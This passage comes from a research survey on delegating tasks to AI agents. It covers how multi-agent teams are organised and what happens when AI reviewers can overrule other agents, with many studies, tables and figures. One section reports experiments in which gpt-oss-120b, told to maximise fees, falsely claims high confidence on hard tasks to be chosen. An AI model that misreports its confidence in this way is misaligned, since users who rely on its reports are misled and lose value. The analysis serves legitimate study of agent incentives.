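| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Each party alone judges 13 of the 15 claims correctly. Following whichever party is more confident gives only 12 correct judgments, because the more confident party is wrong both times they disagree. Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for combining calibrated estimates can do worse than the least accurate party, unless it always follows the same party except when another is completely certain. A safe arrangement would let one party decide and the other correct only obvious errors. Otherwise, someone has to collect data on which party tends to be right when they disagree.

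*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) adds an agent that gains from being chosen. A user can do a task herself at an effort cost *e* and be sure of success, or pay a smaller fee *c* to an AI agent that may fail. Success is worth *r*. If the agent succeeds with probability *ρ*, delegating is better when *rρ* − *c* > *r* − *e*. In the experiment, *r* is 1, *e* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so *ρ* must exceed 0.6.

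The agent knows whether a task is easy, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. It reports one of these two numbers and collects the fee even if it fails. An honest agent always reports the true number, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability: 80% of tasks are easy for able agents and 20% for the others. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or able, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

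In this game, honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the user expected only honest reports, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a confident report. A strategic agent could then bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The user may keep delegating even when she expects bluffs. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. If strategic agents always report 0.85, tasks with a confident report still succeed about 62% of the time, just above her 60% threshold.

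Concern for reputation restrains the agent only partly. Suppose the agent loses its next fee if it fails, and a bluff on a hard task fails with probability 0.85. If the agent gives the current fee a weight of *δ* and the next one 1 − *δ*, it bluffs on every hard task when *δ* > 0.85(1 − *δ*), or when *δ* is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks, and an agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on all of them.

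Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role. They told the model its true chance of success, so it could not give a false report by misjudging itself. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and obtained 3,999 valid reports. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. In settings where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them when the weight on the current fee was highest. One reason is that the model underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

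The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that it should maximise its fees and that its report need not be true. The experiment therefore measures how one model pursues a stated incentive, and it cannot establish how often deployed agents bluff without such instructions. The rate of bluffing on hard tasks also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

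In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers asked plainly and by 19.2 points inside the game. Most of the increase came from a fall in accuracy, from 72.6% to 66.5%, which the researchers could not explain. The game more clearly made the model's confidence less informative. On average, its confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

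The researchers calculate that a user who believes the reports in the first test loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of this loss occurs because bluffing removes information from the reports, so even a user who understands the bluffing cannot recover that part. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment did not test. If all agents are strategic, increasing the share of able ones from none to all reduces the calculated loss from 562% of the potential gain to 36%. If fewer than 64% are able, the user would do better without the agent.

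A principal who can penalise inaccurate reports can also counter exaggeration by setting the approval bar above the chance of success it requires. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), an agent that has a true chance of success *p* and reports *r* incurs an average penalty of (*r* − *p*)², and approval is worth 0.09 to it on the same scale. Suppose the principal wants to approve agents whose chance is at least 0.4. If it sets the bar at 0.4, agents with a chance between 0.1 and 0.4 will exaggerate enough to pass, since (0.4 − 0.1)² is 0.09. If it sets the bar at 0.7, only agents with a chance of at least 0.4 will find it worthwhile to pass.

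The higher bar selects the right agents even though everyone between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. Those reports are false and would mislead anyone who used them for another purpose. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any approval rule that selects perfectly leads to some misreporting. To set the bar, the principal has to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, and the penalty must be large enough, relative to the value of approval, to deter some agents. Raising the bar is not a remedy in the Confidence Game because an inaccurate report there carries no direct penalty.

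### Long tasks, unknown error rates and review

Greenwood and colleagues model a single decision, but an agentic system takes many steps. If each of twenty steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the agent completes all of them without an error 67% of the time. Whether the person or the machine is better placed to act may also change during the task, so one hand-off at the start may not be enough.

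Some models reverse the hand-off. In learning to defer, which *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out formally, a machine decides by default and can pass a case to a person. If all errors are equally serious, it should do this when the person's chance of being right is higher than its own confidence in its best answer. In a maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI and a person each had a piece and needed to get either one to the target. On each turn, the AI chose whether to move its own piece or give the move to the person.

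Three of the four models could solve almost every maze alone. They involved the person in about 80% of opening moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. The fourth, Command R, solved 22% of mazes alone and did not adjust to whose route was shorter. In this game, models that were better at the task were also better at deciding who should act. Whenever a model gave the person an opening move, it also recommended a direction. The test was small, and four of the researchers played the human part.

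The second difficulty is knowing the error rates. A person may learn them from experience, and a principal can widen an agent's authority as its record builds up, but a new agent has no record. Its own forecast of whether it will succeed is a poor substitute. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) notes that such a forecast has to cover a whole sequence of actions, not a single answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Given their forecasts, the models' choices of which tasks to attempt were roughly rational, so the poor choices came from inaccurate forecasts.

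Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. Although they were given no reason to exaggerate, the models overestimated their success rates by 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2 on the easier benchmark) to 41 points (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one).

The result of the four-case example changes if the staff member reviews the machine's proposed credit after the hand-off, before anyone pays it. The machine with the best standalone score was useless as a delegate, but as an adviser it proposes £5 when the log shows no fault and £6 when it shows one. If she knows this, she can infer from the proposal whether the log shows a fault and pay the right credit every time.

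Review also takes effort, and the person may skip it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. If she delegates, the chance of success is *p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ)*φp*_w, where *p*ₐ is the AI's success rate, *p*_w is hers, and *φ* is the share of the AI's errors that she catches and then tries to correct. In the paper's example, she gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, her own success rate is 75%, and the AI costs nothing to use.

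Suppose doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 1.5, and she spots too few of the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Working alone gives her a payoff of 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 1.5 = 3.0. Delegating to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time gives her 2.4, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 65%, delegating gives her 3.1, so she delegates everything. The success rate then falls from 75% to 65%, even though the AI has improved and she has judged her own interests correctly. A colleague who is good at checking would catch about 60% of the AI's errors, and her success rate would rise to 81%.

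Huang and colleagues show that such abrupt switches do not depend on these particular numbers, because for any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls steadily with the share of work she delegates. She therefore prefers to delegate everything or nothing. If she does not check, further improvements in the AI bring the success rate back to its original level only once the AI's own success rate reaches 75%.

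## Experiments that vary how a team of AI agents is organised

In the previous two sections, researchers used models to work out who should decide, based on assumptions about how delegates behave. With AI agents, they can observe that behaviour directly by giving one model the same task under several arrangements. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) reports the most systematic experiment of this kind. The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), is the source of the teamwork threshold in the first section.

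### Five ways to organise the same model

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

| Architecture | Who talks to whom | Source of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does every step | That agent |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact | Their outputs, joined together without comparison |
| Centralised | Three workers report to an orchestrator | The orchestrator, after checking their work |
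| Decentralised | Three agents debate as equals | Agreement among the agents |
| Hybrid | Workers report to an orchestrator and talk to each other a little | The orchestrator |

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight models on two more, which makes 260 configurations. Every system received the same task prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also matched the computing budget, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

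The budgets were less equal than this suggests. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Adding an orchestrator also changes both who decides and who talks to whom, and the experiment measures the combined effect.

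The results varied greatly with the task. The table shows average success rates across models:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
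| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Compared with a single agent, these results range from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on planning. The average effect of using a team, across all benchmarks and architectures, was -0.3%.

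A likely explanation appears in the agents' logs. In the financial tasks, one worker could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker's step was necessary, and the messages between agents used up budget.

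### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from 19 quantities, including the number of agents and the success rate of a single agent on the same task. The number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and its interaction with the single agent's score has a coefficient of -0.236. The two effects cancel when the single agent's score is 0.17 standard deviations above average (0.040/0.236), which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. When the single agent scores higher than that, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers the system's success rate.

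In a validation test on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would beat a single agent in 15. However, the test compares the single agent with the best of four teams, and each score rests on only 20 tasks, so one task solved by luck raises a score by five percentage points. With the four teams' average score in place of the best, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases.

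The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the headline suggests. Results from the same benchmark are not independent, and testing 19 coefficients at once makes some false positives likely. Kim and colleagues corrected for each problem separately, and the interaction behind the threshold was not statistically significant after either correction (*p* = 0.105 and 0.084). The 0.040 used to calculate the threshold is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the threshold's exact location is uncertain.

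Only the single agent's score remains significant after both corrections, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.018. Kim and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the threshold, but the coefficient is positive, so it mainly shows that teams do well on tasks that one agent does well. Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the equation explains a system's performance, not its gain over a single agent. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold more modestly as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

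Kim and colleagues also report that heavy coordination hurts performance more on tasks with many tools. This effect remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but not after correcting for shared benchmarks.

The equation explains 37.3% of the variation in configurations that Kim and colleagues did not use to fit it. A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so detailed measures of coordination add little. The full equation was more useful for predicting which architecture would be best. It was right in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone and 20% for guessing. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best at web research for all three, but the hybrid team was not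 the best for any of them.

There is still a plausible reason to expect some threshold. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) models a discussion in which each round turns a wrong agent right with one fixed probability and a right agent wrong with another. Suppose these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. If 40% of agents start with the right answer, a round adds 0.6 × 0.3 and removes 0.4 × 0.2, which raises accuracy to 50%. If 80% start with the right answer, the same round lowers accuracy to 70%. The break-even point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. Discussion can hurt stronger agents because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. In this account, the threshold depends on how readily agents change their minds and for what reasons, so it need not be 45% for other models or tasks.

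### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These trace-level figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post about the first version of the study, describe the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That description could easily mislead readers into thinking that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers.

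At the task level, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Decentralised teams had more trace-level amplification than centralised ones but a slightly higher success rate, 47.7% against 46.3%.

In the equation, trace-level amplification has no significant effect by itself. Its interaction with the single agent's score remains significant after the correction for shared benchmarks (*p* = 0.030), but does not pass the correction for multiple tests. The interaction suggests that amplification does more harm where a single agent would have done well.

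Checking by an orchestrator reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents overlooked established facts at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. More elaborate structures also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

An orchestrator is also a single point of failure. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested systems whose agents randomly failed to act. A system that routed every result through one coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed one step in five. A team of eight that shared its findings in a common database still solved 22% of a set of mathematics problems when agents missed four steps in five, while a single agent solved 2%. Performance with the database kept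 improving up to 128 agents. Kim and colleagues had concluded that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little capacity for reasoning. That limit may apply mainly to teams whose agents message each other.

### Structure compared with capability

For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues published the score of every model under every architecture. Four of the nine models show the pattern on SWE-bench:

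| Model | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 75% |

Differences between the nine models account for 78% of the variation in scores on SWE-bench and 75% on Terminal-Bench, while differences between architectures account for 2% and 4%. The remaining fifth or so combines chance with interaction (an architecture helping some models and hurting others). Each score is based on 20 tasks, so chance could account for much of that remainder.

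On these two benchmarks, the model's capability mattered far more than the team's architecture. But the comparison includes models that few buyers would choose for software repairs. The five models that solved at least 65% of the SWE-bench tasks when working alone scored within 15 points of each other, while switching architectures moved each one's score by 15 to 40 points. Almost all of that movement was a drop from the single agent's score, so for someone with a strong model, the choice mattered mainly because a bad architecture could make the model perform worse.

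Financial analysis gave the opposite result. When models worked alone, OpenAI's beat Google's and Anthropic's by about 18 points on average, while using a centralised team raised the average model's score by 28 points. On PlanCraft, using an independent team lowered the average model's score by 40 points. Whether structure or capability matters more therefore depends on how well the task can be divided.

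Organising models into teams also narrowed the differences between them. On web research, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored 45%, 36% and 34% alone. With the best team for each model, they scored 48%, 50% and 48%. A company with a weaker model could close most of the gap by organising it into a good team, but this would take more computing.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams doing web research. With all three developers' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, scoring 21% against 19% with OpenAI's, 42% against 37% with Anthropic's and 23% against 18% with Google's. The gaps are small for 100 tasks, but they don't support the intuition that the best model should be in charge.

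All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule holds for a set with some newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two small Qwen3.5 models, but none of the leading models of 2026. The agents handled customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with another AI model playing the customer. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and gave each team a token limit based on how many tokens the single agent had used.

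Over about 7,950 conversations, they found no benefit from teams with their standard simulated customer. The weighted average effect was a loss of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule clearly predicts a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best equalled the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Dividing the work did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to records either, and teams more often ran out of budget or failed to act.

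Their estimated trend is too uncertain to show whether the benefit of teams declines as models improve. The team also had a serious design flaw, because the orchestrator decided which changes to make without seeing the technical description of the tools, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change records were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this problem and repeat the experiment if it occurred, but they did not run the full repeat. In one case near the 45% threshold, replacing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The retailer from the earlier examples should probably start with one refund agent, but this study doesn't rule out that a better-designed team would do better.

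### Coordination or just more attempts

A team of agents may beat a single agent partly because it produces several answers, since a single model also improves when it tries several times and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tests for this in an audit of nine studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt, the team no longer did better once the single agent could sample repeatedly. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with matched budgets, such as repeated sampling.

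Choi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the nine studies, and their results show how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents who debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote among the same five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points higher than a single attempt but lowered the five agents' accuracy by 3.2 points compared with their initial vote.

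The audit covers published comparisons, many of them on question-answering tasks, and doesn't imply that coordination never helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the workers in the financial tasks gathered different documents, which an agent that searches too narrowly might not find even after repeated attempts.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Studies comparing teams of equals with teams under a leader have produced conflicting results. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) tested four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on commonsense and social reasoning. In flat teams, agents answered separately, debated and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave each subordinate instructions, chose the final answer and could overrule the majority. Flat teams did better in 15 of 16 combinations of model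 and task, by an average of 5.26 percentage points on the researchers' calculation. The differences on the two social tasks were not statistically significant.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found mostly the reverse. They organised agents like a company, with managers who plan the work and assign skills, a second layer that drafts and reviews an answer, and a third that prepares the final output. This hierarchy beat a flat team in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 63.1 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, against 31.1 for the flat team. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models.

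These experiments compare whole frameworks, so the teams differ in more than authority. In the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, the teams whose leader could overrule members also differed from the flat teams in their prompts, size and way of combining answers. A flat team might have won because voting cancels random errors rather than because its members were equals. In OrgAgent, the hierarchy could choose how many agents to use and which skills they should have. In the flat team, seven agents discussed for up to three rounds, with no planning stage to reduce their number.

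The scoring may also have favoured the hierarchy in OrgAgent. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the two benchmarks where it always won, are scored with F1, which rewards overlap with the words of the correct answer and penalises extra words. A correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores only 0.33 out of 1. A separate final stage that trims answers to the required format could raise this score without improving the reasoning. The hierarchy also declined to answer 19% to 37% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions in its standard setting, while the flat team almost never declined. Trimming answers and declining unanswerable questions are both useful, but a developer could try to get the same behaviour from one agent with a better prompt. The hierarchy had no consistent advantage on MuSR, which scores only whether the answer is right.

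*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) tests the effect of authority more cleanly by comparing two teams that differ only in whether a worker must follow the manager's comments.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test that came closer to isolating the effect of hierarchy. The company asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

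The five models, by contrast, coordinated in very different ways. With 80 agents, swarms of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed its changes.

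This supports the view that capability matters more than formal structure, but only for a weak kind of structure. The chief executive's formal authority came from a prompt, and Anthropic mentions no permissions that would have let it block another agent's work. The quality of the games was also a poor way to compare the prompts, since every version failed.

### Teams whose members know different things

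If all agents start with the same information, discussion cannot add any, although it may help them use what they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for an ideal reasoner. Teams are therefore most useful when their members know different things and share what they know.

Anthropic tested groups of AI agents on hidden profiles, a type of problem from research on human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and vote for one. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, while the facts that only individual agents hold favour the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it used.

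For most of the models tested, giving all the facts to one decision-maker raised accuracy by more than 60 points, at least as much as replacing them with Mythos 5 in a group would have done. For Mythos 5, the same change raised accuracy by only about 15 points. The benefit shrank as the model improved, as the opposing view in the first section predicts. But it didn't disappear, and an organisation cannot always put all the facts in one place, for instance when privacy rules keep customer records apart.

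More capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to help other agents, in a setting where helping had no downside for the helper, and capability did not predict how much they helped. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

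Letting agents choose their own work can also matter. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, coordinate through a forum and review each other's findings. It compared them with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two arrangements used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so much of the coordinated agents' advantage came from being allowed to search more widely. The two arrangements had only 12 flaws in common. With Opus 4.8, the coordinated agents found 41 flaws.

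## Experiments on the power to review and overrule another agent

Many of the teams in the previous section had an agent that checked the others' work, but most of those experiments changed the whole team structure. Several experiments from 2026 vary something narrower, such as whether one agent can send another's work back, replace its decision or only comment on it. They show that an AI reviewer can make good work worse. The damage depends on what the reviewer can check and how binding its verdict is.

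### A manager that can demand revisions

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five AI agents write business reports on gaming laptops. A researcher gathered product specifications and customer reviews, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report, a critic checked its claims, and a manager passed the work along. For each of 43 laptops, a flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report, for 86 runs in total. Both teams had the same model in each role, chosen at random from five models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

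The manager of a flat team could only comment, while the manager of a hierarchical team could reject an agent's work and require a revision up to twice per report, a power called loop-back authority. Agents faced no penalty for ignoring an order to revise.

The same five models then rated every report from 1 to 5. Flat teams scored about a tenth of a point higher on both utility, which covers strategic depth, root-cause analysis and practical advice (*d* = 0.42), and clarity of writing (*d* = 0.34). Here *d* is the average gap between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

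The gap came from the revisions the manager demanded. The hierarchical writer's first draft did not differ measurably from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or hedging. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and softened its claims. The final hierarchical reports were no longer than the flat ones but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager never used its authority, the hierarchical reports scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the flat ones.

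This evidence depends heavily on AI judges whose ratings agreed poorly with each other. The utility result holds whichever judge the researchers leave out, but the clarity result is no longer statistically significant if they leave out any one of three judges. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote them. They preferred the flat team's report in only 21 of 39 choices, and one of them mostly preferred the hierarchical team's reports. The AI judges may also have penalised caution that a careful reader would want. For example, changing "the fan is faulty" to "the fan may be faulty" arguably improves a report when the evidence is six customer reviews.

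Many scores were close to the maximum, so the manager had little to improve. On practical advice, 98% of scores were at least 4.9. The researchers checked the specifications against the product listings, and 85 of the 86 reports had restated all of them correctly, so there were few factual errors for a manager to correct. All the reports were about one kind of product, and the result may not carry over to code or longer documents.

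The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the manager's authority. The flat teams never revised their reports, and their manager read only the latest piece of work, while the hierarchical manager read everything. A test of authority alone would let both kinds of team revise and make the manager's comments binding in only one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against having agents revise their work at a manager's request than against hierarchy. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have authority to send work back only when it can verify that work.

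### Reviewers that can check the work

Software offers a test of that conclusion, because a reviewer can run the code. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of organising checks for seven coding models. In four of them, a separate critic examined the finished work with a fresh context. It could run its own tests but could not edit anything, and it sent its findings back to the agent for repair. The table shows average changes in the success rate, in percentage points:

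| Who checks the work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, following an instruction given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | -1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | -0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times if the system rejects the work |
| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

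In one task, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the task finished, but the critic then tried a line in which the date came before the internet address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. Unlike a manager's opinion that a report is weak, a failing test is evidence the agent can reproduce.

The critic did not have to be a top model. Qwen3.7-Plus reviewed all seven agents, most of which cost several times as much per token. Using four critics instead of one raised the average Terminal-Bench score by another 3.1 points, at 1.33 times the total cost. But the gains were uneven. On SWE-bench, Kimi K2.7 Code gained 14 to 21 points, depending on which of the four critic designs was used, while GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 points with one of them. Zhang and colleagues used small sets of tasks, chosen to leave room for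 improvement, so a company should not expect the same gains on its ordinary work.

A reviewer's correct criticism cannot improve an answer if the agent writing the answer ignores it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to two kinds of team. One had a planner, an executor who wrote the answer and a specialist reviewer. The other had three agents with equal roles, who discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. Every agent in both teams used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

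| | Specialist reviewer | Approval by all three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticisms after which the answer changed | 34% | 94% |
| Rate of repair guided by criticism | 5% | 29% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The specialist was the better critic, but the executor could acknowledge its warnings and keep the same answer. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism made the results worse. Putting the criticism directly into the text the executor was working from closed part of the gap. The two teams also communicated differently, and the peers used about 50% more tokens, so the comparison can't show that binding approval alone caused the gap.

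A single agent with repeated attempts solved 78.8% of the problems, using about an eighth of the specialist team's tokens. Teams outscored that agent by at most about two points on the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, and by roughly 10 to 20 points on levels six to nine.

Even an agent that accepts a correct warning may not be able to fix the error. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when an agent correctly flagged an answer as wrong, the replacement answer was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time. A second wrong answer does little harm in a mathematics test, but when an agent makes payments, the second error could be worse than the first.

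*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that the choice of reviewer also matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then each judged all 100 answers, and Gemini could revise each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final score |
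|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model was best at finding its own errors, but it also rejected a third of its right answers. These 18 mistaken rejections did little damage only because the reviewer had no real authority to enforce them, and the model repeated its original answer in 15 cases. In the other three, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. If it had done so in all 18, the final score would have been 43, nine points lower than with no review.

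This was a small pilot, and the difference between 64 and 58 is not statistically significant. With only one successful reviewer, it is unclear whether gpt-oss-20b did better because of its ability or because it comes from a different model family. Review by gpt-oss-20b also used about five times as many tokens per problem as a single answer. Tanveer does not report how well the original model could have done using those tokens for repeated attempts.

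### Limiting what a reviewer can overrule

In the experiments so far, the original agent made the revision. If the reviewer can instead replace the agent's decision directly, the agent can no longer ignore bad advice. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tests two rules for this situation. In each task, the agent has seven options. Its first duty is to meet a fixed requirement, and its second is to choose the best option that does. In one set of tasks, the options are portfolios of public projects. A portfolio must stay within a budget and serve enough people in a protected group, and the best one brings the greatest public benefit. In the other set, which Ali calls spatial, the options are policies at different distances from what seven parties want. The policy must be close enough to one protected party's wishes, and the best one has the smallest total distance from all seven.

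A proposal can be in one of three states:

- correct, if it is the best option that satisfies the requirement
- violating, if it breaks the requirement
- suboptimal, if it satisfies the requirement but a better option exists

The reviewer sees the task and the proposal and recommends an option. Under broad override, that recommendation becomes the decision if the software can read it. Under an evidence gate, the reviewer must record evidence that the proposal breaks the requirement and the replacement does not, and a program must confirm this against the task data. Otherwise the original proposal stands. Ali applied both rules to the same review output, so any difference in the results comes from the rule.

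At the online retailer, broad override would let a supervising agent change any refund. With an evidence gate, it could change a refund only by citing a record that contradicts the claim, such as proof that the customer never bought the item. Aghion and Tirole described a principal who refuses approval until the delegate supplies evidence, whereas the gate requires the reviewer to supply it.

Let *π* be the share of proposals in a given state. Let *δ* be the effect of the gate in that state, meaning the chance of ending with the best option under the gate minus the chance under broad override. Under either rule, the overall chance of ending with the best option is the average of the chances in the three states, weighted by their shares. Subtracting one average from the other gives the expected effect of the gate:

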